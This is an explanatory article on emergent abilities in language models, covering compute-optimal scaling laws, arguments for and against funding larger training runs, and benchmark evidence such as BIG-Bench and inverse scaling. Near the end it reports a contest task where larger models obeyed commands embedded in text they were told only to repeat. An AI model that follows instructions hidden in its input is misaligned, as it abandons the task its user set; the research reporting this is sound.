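# Emergent abilities in AI and the case for larger training runs

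## Training scale, loss and what counts as an emergent ability

In AI research, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have. The term spread in 2022, after researchers noticed that large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) did no better than chance on certain tests until they reached some size, and then did far better. AI companies keep paying for larger training runs partly because they expect more such abilities to follow. People disagree about whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers score the tests. They also disagree about whether the jumps, real or not, justify the money and risk of building still larger models. Both disputes depend on how training works and on what "emergent" means.

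### What a training run is

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A training run sets the parameters, starting from random values and working through a body of text. At each step, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

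The random seed is the number that sets the starting values and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end as slightly different models. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save partway through a run. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see when something changed during training.

Three quantities describe the size of a run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They are linked by a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments costs about twice that again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists parameter and token counts for several well-known models,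 and the rule turns them into compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 |
| LLaMA-3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,875 |

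LLaMA-3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice the compute to train. Meta trained it for so long because a small model is cheap to run. A statement such as "this ability appears at 100 billion parameters" therefore means little without the number of tokens the model was trained on.

### Loss and the scaling law

Pre-training is the stage in which a model predicts the next token of general text, before it is trained on instructions or particular tasks. The usual measure of success is the pre-training loss, and lower is better. Chang's university lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, define this loss as the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth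 would give a loss of 2.30.

Loss falls in a regular way as runs grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many finished runs, that describes the fall. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

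L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, even to someone who knows everything about how people write. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss, the only part that a larger run can lower.

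A developer usually knows the compute budget in advance and has to divide it. More parameters mean fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

As N rises the first penalty falls and the second grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The best split therefore keeps the two penalties in the same proportion at every budget. Solving for N and D gives

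N_opt = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

With these values back in the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate:

L_opt(C) = E + K · C^(−ab/(a+b))

where K is a constant. This is the compute-optimal power law. Each time compute grows by a given factor, the reducible loss shrinks by a given factor.

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 in 2022. Others have since corrected this fit, but it still illustrates how reducible loss falls as compute grows. The exponent on compute is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by roughly 30%, since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it twice takes more than 8,000 times.

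The gains look even smaller in absolute terms. With the other published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7) and the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues give as Gopher's budget, the formula yields a loss of about 1.93, of which 0.24 is reducible. A budget ten times as large lowers the loss to about 1.86, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 14.5% to 15.6%.

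### How later work changed the fit

The 2022 law corrected earlier work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Hoffmann's group then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. This was a good check on the theory, but it compared only one pair of large models, which also differed in the optimiser (the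 rule for making the adjustments) and slightly in how they split text into tokens.

The review *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, June 2026) separately covers the conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results, training when data run short, and the practical difficulties of fitting. Fitting problems directly affected the 2022 exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula and obtained a = 0.348, b = 0.366 and E = 1.82. The earlier fitting program had stopped too soon, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding b to 0.28 had made the error worse. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

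With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. The higher E also leaves less loss to reduce, about 0.16 at Gopher's compute budget compared with 0.24 under the old constants. The reducible loss can only be calculated by subtracting an estimate of E from the total loss, so it changes whenever that estimate changes.

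The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes a fit to runs on C4, a different collection of web pages. Both exponents were about 0.353, but the fitting procedure required them to be equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when the exponents are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget.

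For anyone deciding on a much larger run, how well a scaling formula extrapolates matters more than how precisely its exponents are estimated. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the target widens. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) report that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. The Chinchilla formula also counts repeated text as if it were new, and the runs Hoffmann's group used to fit it made less than one full pass through their text.

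### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, so it can hide large changes in particular skills. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on being able to add, and that a model goes from hopeless to good at addition, so that its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5. This lowers the overall loss by 0.00045, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. The scaling law has no term for addition or any other particular skill.

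Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Exact match, for instance, gives credit only when the whole answer is right. They often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question in the model's input, with no further training. One very common benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

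### The 2022 definition

The idea behind "emergence" is older than language models. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could therefore work out from those laws how large and complicated things behave. He saw the beginnings of a general theory of how a "shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation takes place" in many-body physics, the study of large numbers of interacting particles.

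In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) took up the idea through an essay by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and applied it to model scale. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They described performance as staying near random up to some threshold of scale, then climbing well above random. They called this change a phase transition, the physicists' term for events such as water freezing, and concluded that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

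It is easy to confuse three properties attributed to emergent abilities: absence at small scale, sharpness, and unpredictability. The one-sentence definition includes only absence at small scale. Sharpness comes from the chart, and unpredictability is an inference.

A finding that smaller models lack an ability applies only to the models tested and the way they were built. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on written instructions (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same instruction-following behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

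An ability can be absent in small models and still appear gradually and predictably in larger ones. For example, scores on a benchmark might leave chance level at 10^21 FLOP and then gain five points with every tenfold increase in compute. The ability would meet the one-sentence definition of emergence, because small models lack it and large ones have it. But the scores would rise steadily, and anyone who had seen the first part of the rise could extrapolate the rest.

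A property can also be absent at small scales and appear suddenly at a larger one, yet still be predictable. A lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass will not sustain a chain reaction, and a slightly larger one will. Physicists estimated the critical mass before anyone had assembled one, because they had measured the quantities that determine it. The definition of emergence leaves open whether language models offer anything comparable, since it rules out only prediction by extending the flat part of a curve. There might still be warning signs in some other measurement. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that still scored near chance, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

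Progress on an ability can surprise forecasters even when existing models already have that ability. In 2021, when GPT-3 had already scored 43.9% on MMLU, well above guessing, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. Because the forecasts were for dates, not amounts of compute, the forecasters may have underestimated how fast developers would move rather than how well a model trained with a given amount of compute would perform.

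Real cases often leave one of the three undecided. Word in Context is a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance on it when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. So the ability was absent in the smaller models, and the people best placed to predict it had proposed a different solution. Sharpness is harder to establish, because the next PaLM model down had 62 billion parameters and roughly a tenth of the compute, and two points that far apart fit a sudden jump and a steady climb equally well.

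## The argument that scale brings new abilities and so deserves more money

People who favour larger training runs usually give one of two reasons, and often both. One is that more compute makes models better by a steady, predictable amount. The other is that each new run several times larger than earlier ones brings abilities that nobody could have obtained or foreseen from smaller models. Both are reasons for a developer to pay for the next run, but they need different evidence.

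The steady-gains version has two premises of its own:

1. Pre-training loss falls by a predictable amount as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss makes a model better at tasks that people value.

The new-abilities version has three:

3. Earlier scale-ups produced abilities that smaller models lacked.
4. Those abilities needed the scale, so no cheaper method would have produced them.
5. The next scale-up will produce more of them.

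Nothing follows about money until either version adds one more:

6. The improvement is worth more than it costs, counting any harm it does.

Hardly anyone who makes the argument sets it out like this, and most of its defenders argue for only some of the premises.

### The case for steady gains

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that a developer can apparently spend any amount and get "continuous and predictable gains". He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop in the near future.

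The argument depends mainly on the claim about value. Let R be the resources and I the intelligence, with I = log₁₀ R, so that ten times the resources add one unit of intelligence. If value were merely exponential in intelligence, V = 10^(kI), then V = R^k. With k = 0.5, ten times the spending would multiply value by about three, and each extra dollar would add less value than the one before. With k above 1, value would grow faster than spending. Super-exponential growth means that the exponent keeps rising as models improve, so it must pass 1 eventually. Altman offers no measurement of the current exponent. He is also describing value to society, and a developer collects only part of that. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold in a year, the developer has little time to collect it.

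Altman's evidence for predictable gains is the scaling laws, which forecast loss. They don't show whether a lower loss makes a model more useful, a question that *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) treats more carefully than Altman does. The paper came from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, who runs the company, is a co-author. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments in large models" because a developer can work out the cost of a run beforehand. If some valuable output also improves smoothly with loss, the developer can work out the return too, whereas in most speculative research neither figure is available in advance.

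Ganguli and colleagues point out that nobody can know which search queries a better model will improve, but a search company can earn its money on the average over all of them. In a small test, they used language models of different sizes to recommend products or films to users. The models had hardly any training data specific to this task, and the larger ones did it better.

Supporters of scaling also cite an older argument from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods built on human expertise. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton found similar histories in speech recognition and computer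 vision.

This is good evidence about which methods to choose but much weaker evidence about how much to spend. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A developer who accepts this should prefer methods that can use more computation, but might reasonably wait for the price to drop before buying it. Sutton wrote before GPT-3 and made no claim about language models or sudden abilities.

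### The case for new abilities

The writer known as Gwern made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarising, but GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern saw this as one of the "blessings of scale", in which problems disappear when networks, data and compute become large enough.

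Gwern also suggested a mechanism. A small network can lower its loss by memorising examples and picking up surface patterns. As the data grow, they include so many different sums that memorising them takes more room than a general procedure for adding, and training eventually favours the procedure. On this view, larger runs should keep replacing shortcuts with real skills. They also looked cheap. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and that a run 100 times larger would cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

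In the essay, Gwern admits to having expected the scaling curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. They had not, which counts in favour of predictable loss. Gwern also found it odd that the standard benchmarks largely missed the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The impression of a leap came largely from using the model and reading what it wrote, so a harsh scoring rule cannot explain it, but nobody had measured it either. Gwern did not predict when future abilities would appear, asking only, "How do we predict what emerges when?" Two years later, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent" and that the benefits of scale were still arriving.

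Jacob Steinhardt, whose essay supplied the 2022 definition of emergence, argued more cautiously. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives four historical examples of emergence in machine learning. In *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to the same series, he concluded that since scale had changed these systems qualitatively before, people should expect it to do so again. In the appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, he conceded that extrapolating from four cases was "pretty sketchy", because somebody could have picked them to tell a story. He therefore looked at other sciences and found emergence to be very common, especially in biology, which he thought most like machine learning.

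The comparison with biology gives some reason to expect surprises from larger models, but no estimate of how often they will occur and no reason to think they will be useful. Steinhardt wrote because he was worried about the risks of future systems, not to ask anyone to fund larger runs. Given that worry, the possibility of surprises is a reason to prepare.

### What a developer can promise an investor

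The two versions of the argument are hard to combine in a funding pitch. A developer can tell an investor that ten times the compute will cut the reducible loss by roughly a third, and they can check this when the run ends. But if nobody can foresee an ability, the developer can't tell the investor what it will be, when it will appear or how much it will be worth.

A developer who cannot predict which abilities a larger model will gain might still argue that every large scale-up so far has produced a few valuable surprises. Venture capital investors reason similarly when they don't know which of their companies will succeed but have some idea of how many usually do. This would be a reasonable argument if someone had also counted the failures, because a list of successes does not give a success rate. Wei and colleagues tabulated more than 20 emergent abilities, but they also reported dozens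 of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Those tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many contributors. Even when a skill does emerge, it may be worth almost nothing to a customer, as with unscrambling the letters of a word.

The main argument of Ganguli and colleagues' paper is that predictable loss, together with impressive results, attracts money and speeds up development, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what will happen when a company releases the model. They compare loss to seasonal averages, which can be steady, and abilities to daily weather, which varies a great deal. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model scored 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. If a dangerous ability followed the same path,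 safety tests on the smaller models would not detect it.

They also tested whether language models could predict if a defendant would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should be used for. Nobody had built the models to do this. Given descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

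The experiment is better evidence for hidden abilities than for sudden ones. Accuracy rose with model size without any obvious leap, and the toxicity of the models' text also rose smoothly in a separate test. People had overlooked the ability because they had not thought to test for it. A developer could face the same hazard even if every ability improved gradually.

Ganguli and colleagues name two motives besides profit for building large models. The models help scientific research, and they bring prestige, which helps an organisation recruit researchers and sell unrelated services. So companies may keep paying for larger runs without being convinced by the argument, and their spending is only weak evidence that they are.

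### "Implies" and "raises the question"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* is the paper most closely tied to the new-abilities version of the argument, and its abstract has two wordings. In one, emergence "implies" that additional scaling could further expand the range of what language models can do. In the other, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Wei and colleagues write only that it "raises the question" of whether scaling could do so. Wei and Tay (2022) kept the weaker wording in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a Google Research post, and also asked whether developers could unlock such abilities without more scale, since compute is expensive.

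The difference is smaller than it first appears, because even the stronger sentence contains "could". But someone setting a budget would probably read "implies" as a forecast, which the evidence in the paper does not support. The definition compares existing models, so nothing follows from it about an untrained model unless one also assumes that the pattern will continue.

The paper also contains evidence that scale was not always the cause of new abilities. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and a different architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had tested each factor separately because the runs would have cost too much. They also cite InstructGPT, in which human raters preferred the output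 of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of much larger models after it was trained further on human feedback.

Wei and colleagues allow that hardware limits could stop scaling before some abilities appear, that tasks very unlike the training data might never become possible, and that an ability could emerge and then level off below a useful standard. Their strongest evidence for continuing to scale is Word in Context, a task on which a larger PaLM model succeeded without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. This shows that giving up on scale can be premature, but not how often it is. Wei and colleagues were aware that people would use their work in funding decisions. They note that research on emergent abilities "incentivizes scaling language models" and give this as a reason to watch for risks that grow with scale.

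### The sceptics

Some people doubt that the recipe can continue. *Will scaling work*, an essay from 2023, is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic estimates that training an AI reliable and capable enough to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 FLOP, and 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. The second figure follows roughly from the first. At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D², so a 10^35 FLOP training run would use about 6 × 10^17 tokens, nearly 40,000 times as many as Meta used for LLaMA-3 8B.

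The compute estimate was a poor guide, and even the sceptic called the curves behind it "handwavy". AI systems have since done publishable research after far smaller training runs. The worry about text has held up better, because the supply of good human writing is finite however much compute a company buys.

Ilya Sutskever made that worry central to a broader objection. He had helped to start the scaling era as a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, then left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which does research without selling products. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research. He agreed that pre-training had worked and, much as Ganguli and colleagues had, said companies love it because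 it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". But he said that the data will run out, and that the field had more companies than ideas because everyone was copying the same recipe.

He objected mainly to the version of the argument based on new abilities. He said a model trained at 100 times the scale would be different "for sure", but he did not believe that everything would be transformed. He thought the most basic fault in current models was that they generalise far worse than people do, and he expected a new way of learning to fix it. Developing such ideas takes some compute, but not necessarily the largest amount ever used. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 graphics chips for any one experiment.

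Three days later Sutskever added on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a retreat, since he had already said in the interview that larger models would be better, though The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) treats it as a retreat. He also had a commercial interest in his view, because SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and would gain if ideas mattered more than compute. Altman and Anthropic's researchers have the opposite interest.

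In July 2026 SSI made a deal with the chip maker Nvidia that would increase its compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The deal was consistent with his earlier views. He had told Patel that much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system, and he had always planned to find the idea first and scale it up afterwards. Outsiders still had little evidence for judging the idea in late August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described the company's product as something it might be about to reveal.

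Part of this disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Gwern and Wei's group mostly meant larger pre-training runs. Altman includes the compute a model uses while answering. Sutskever said companies were moving their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed, and that he would hardly call that scaling. If "scale" covers every productive use of compute, almost any advance will seem to confirm the argument, so a fair test has to specify what grew and what stayed the same.

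### What would count for or against each premise

| Premise | A finding that would support it | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably with compute | Forecasts made before a much larger run match its final loss | Loss levels off early, or fresh training text runs out |
| Lower loss makes models better at valued tasks | Models with lower loss do better at real work, whatever their design | Loss keeps falling while performance at real work stalls |
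| Earlier scale-ups produced abilities that smaller models lacked | Small models stay at chance under every reasonable metric and prompt | Finer scoring reveals partial ability in small models |
| Those abilities needed the scale | Better data and training repeatedly fail to produce them in small models | A much smaller model gains the same ability by a cheaper route |
| The next scale-up will produce more | A count that includes failures shows new abilities arriving at a steady rate | Larger runs improve old abilities and add no new ones |
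| The improvement is worth more than it costs | The benefits of a larger model exceed the cost of the run and the harm | The harm outweighs the benefits, or a cheaper method gives the same benefits |

A finding can weaken one version of the argument and strengthen the other. If finer scoring showed small models improving steadily at a task they had seemed unable to do, the ability would no longer be a surprise that only scale could deliver. But a developer could then forecast the ability and estimate what it would earn, which would make the larger run easier to fund. Similarly, a training technique that gives a small model an ability once found only in large ones removes one reason to build large models, but it may provide another if it works even better in large models.

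## Benchmark scores plotted against model scale

The claim that larger models gained new abilities rests mainly on a set of charts from 2022. Wei and colleagues made the charts from scores that other groups had published for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each point showed one model's training compute on the horizontal axis and its test score on the vertical axis, and a line joined the models of each family.

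Most of the lines have few points. GPT-3 came in eight sizes and LaMDA in 13, but Gopher and Chinchilla had four each and PaLM had three. The gap below the largest model is often very wide. For three tests, the table gives the largest model that scored near guessing level and the next one up, with training compute in brackets.

| Test | Family | Last model near guessing level | Next model up | Increase in compute |
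|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7B (1.2 × 10^22) | 13B (2.3 × 10^22) | 2 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29B (2.3 × 10^22) | 68B (1.2 × 10^23) | 5 times |
| MMLU average | GPT-3 | 13B (2.3 × 10^22) | 175B (3.1 × 10^23) | 14 times |
| MMLU average | Gopher | 7.1B (1.3 × 10^22) | 280B (5.5 × 10^23) | 43 times |
| MMLU average | Chinchilla | 7.1B (8.5 × 10^21) | 70B (5.6 × 10^23) | 66 times |
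| Word in Context | PaLM | 62B (2.9 × 10^23) | 540B (2.5 × 10^24) | 9 times |

### Arithmetic and exam questions

The usual threshold for three-digit arithmetic, 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is where GPT-3's scores first rise above zero. At that size the model still got more than nine in ten sums wrong, and only the 175-billion-parameter model was usually right. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the largest model answered 94.2% of subtraction problems correctly, an even higher share than for addition. Requiring half the answers to be right would move the threshold to 175 billion parameters and 14 times the compute.

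OpenAI's researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating rather than recalling answers.

Compute alone did not determine when this ability appeared. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model used the same compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 but still scored close to zero. The method also mattered, since fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions began to help at only 40 million parameters.

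On MMLU, the set of exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. None of the three families had a model between those amounts, so the charts cannot show where the rise began. Wei and Tay describe the same results as a rise "above 10^22" FLOP, which fits the data equally well.

### Word in Context

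Word in Context is a test of word meaning on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% even with 32 solved examples in its input, and OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings of the question without success. Chinchilla, with nearly twice GPT-3's compute, also stayed at chance. A PaLM model with about eight times GPT-3's compute finally beat chance, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

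PaLM's success showed that a model that reads only from left to right can tell word senses apart, but not that it must be huge to do so. OpenAI's own results table includes BERT-Large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters that reads in both directions. It scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task. The smaller GPT-3 models lacked the ability to do the task from a prompt, without any training on it. That ability is valuable because it lets a customer use one model for many jobs, but its absence does not show that small models cannot tell word senses apart.

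### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means showing a model worked examples that include the reasoning, so that it writes out its own reasoning before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that this helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. In Wei and colleagues' chart for LaMDA, the method overtakes ordinary prompting on maths word problems at about 10^23 FLOP. The largest PaLM model used the method to solve 57% of the maths word problems in GSM8K.

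Wei and colleagues use "emergent" slightly differently for prompting techniques. They call a technique emergent if it has no effect, or lowers scores, until models reach some size. The threshold is therefore the size at which scores with the technique begin to exceed scores without it, and it changes if either way of prompting improves.

Training data may matter as well as model size. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, suggests that training on computer code may help models reason step by step. This is speculation based on a pattern across published models, which differ in many other ways.

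### BIG-Bench and the list of 137

The largest source of examples was BIG-Bench, and two members of Wei's group sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly with scale, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat guessing. On another 27, models beat guessing but size made no consistent difference. Scores fell with scale on five, and the remaining eight fit none of these groups, mostly because they had too few examples or incomplete results.

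Including tasks that did not improve partly addresses the problem of counting only successes. By 2022, abilities had emerged on about a third of the tasks, while performance on about a fifth had not changed. But the count gives a task about emoji film titles the same weight as one about debugging code, so it is a poor guide to how much revenue the next model might bring in. The type of task also didn't help much in predicting which abilities would emerge. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised Wei's group.

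The creators of BIG-Bench had proposed a more mechanical test. Put the models in order of size and let dᵢ be the change in score from one model to the next. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to the smaller model. The two measures are then

linearity = I / √(mean of dᵢ²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of dᵢ²)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call the second formula the "emergence score" in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose five models score 25, 36, 47, 58 and 69. Every step is 11 points, so both measures equal 4. If the scores are instead 25, 26, 25, 27 and 69, the one big step hardly affects the median but dominates the mean, so breakthroughness rises to about 28 and linearity falls to about 2.

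The breakthroughness formula uses the order of the models but not the distance between them. If scores rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, four evenly spaced models would have a breakthroughness of 3. Chinchilla's four actual sizes would give 5.4 because of the wide gap below the largest. The measure can also become very large when several small models get almost the same score.

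*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applied both measures to OPT, a family of models from Meta, and found that they did not identify the patterns reliably without a check by eye. The study selected six breakthrough tasks and 12 linear ones. Wei's group had classed two of the six as smooth and three of the 12 as emergent, so some tasks appeared to improve suddenly in one set of models and steadily in another. OPT's saved checkpoints provided many more data points along each training run, and scores on the breakthrough tasks rose gradually across them, although they were noisy.

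Wei later collected the examples in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from individual papers, and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total depends heavily on how one counts. MMLU's average score is a single case in the original paper, but the list counts each of the 51 subjects as an ability. It also counts three BIG-Bench tasks about metaphors separately.

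The entries are not independent evidence either, because half of them come from two models. The list attributes 44 MMLU subjects to the largest Chinchilla model and 25 BIG-Bench tasks to the largest PaLM model, and in both cases the next-smaller model is not close in size. Another seven MMLU subjects appear at Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter size, where the average was still near chance. Luck could account for one or two of these, since there are 57 subjects and a typical one has about 250 questions. Wei nevertheless concluded from the list that further scaling would produce more abilities.

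### Scores that fall as models grow

Some scores fall as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions, after also testing them on models that the entrants could not see. No entry met the standard for either of the top two prize levels. Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must end the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and finish the proverb.

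McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes for scores that fall as models grow. A larger model may rely more on memorised text than on its instructions, copy common human mistakes more faithfully, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow a misleading pattern in the examples. In a multiple-choice test with the word "not" added to each question, small models scored near chance. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, many model families fell below chance because they could answer the original question but failed to account for the "not".

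On a logic task, accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as the models grew. This is one of the most dramatic results but also one of the least certain, because the right answer was always "yes" and the larger models may simply have become more likely to answer "no".

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As scale increased, scores fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier, distracting task that larger models learn to ignore, but they did not test this. Even where scores recovered, the largest model often still scored close to or below the smallest. Adding a single solved example to the prompt stopped the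 steady decline on all four remaining tasks, so more scale was not the only remedy.

Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. In another contest task, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Models improved until about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, as they became better at following instructions and began to obey the embedded commands. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to be safer. A falling curve is also a poor guide to how the next model will perform. GPT-4, which came later, was almost perfect on the logic task but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered proverbs.

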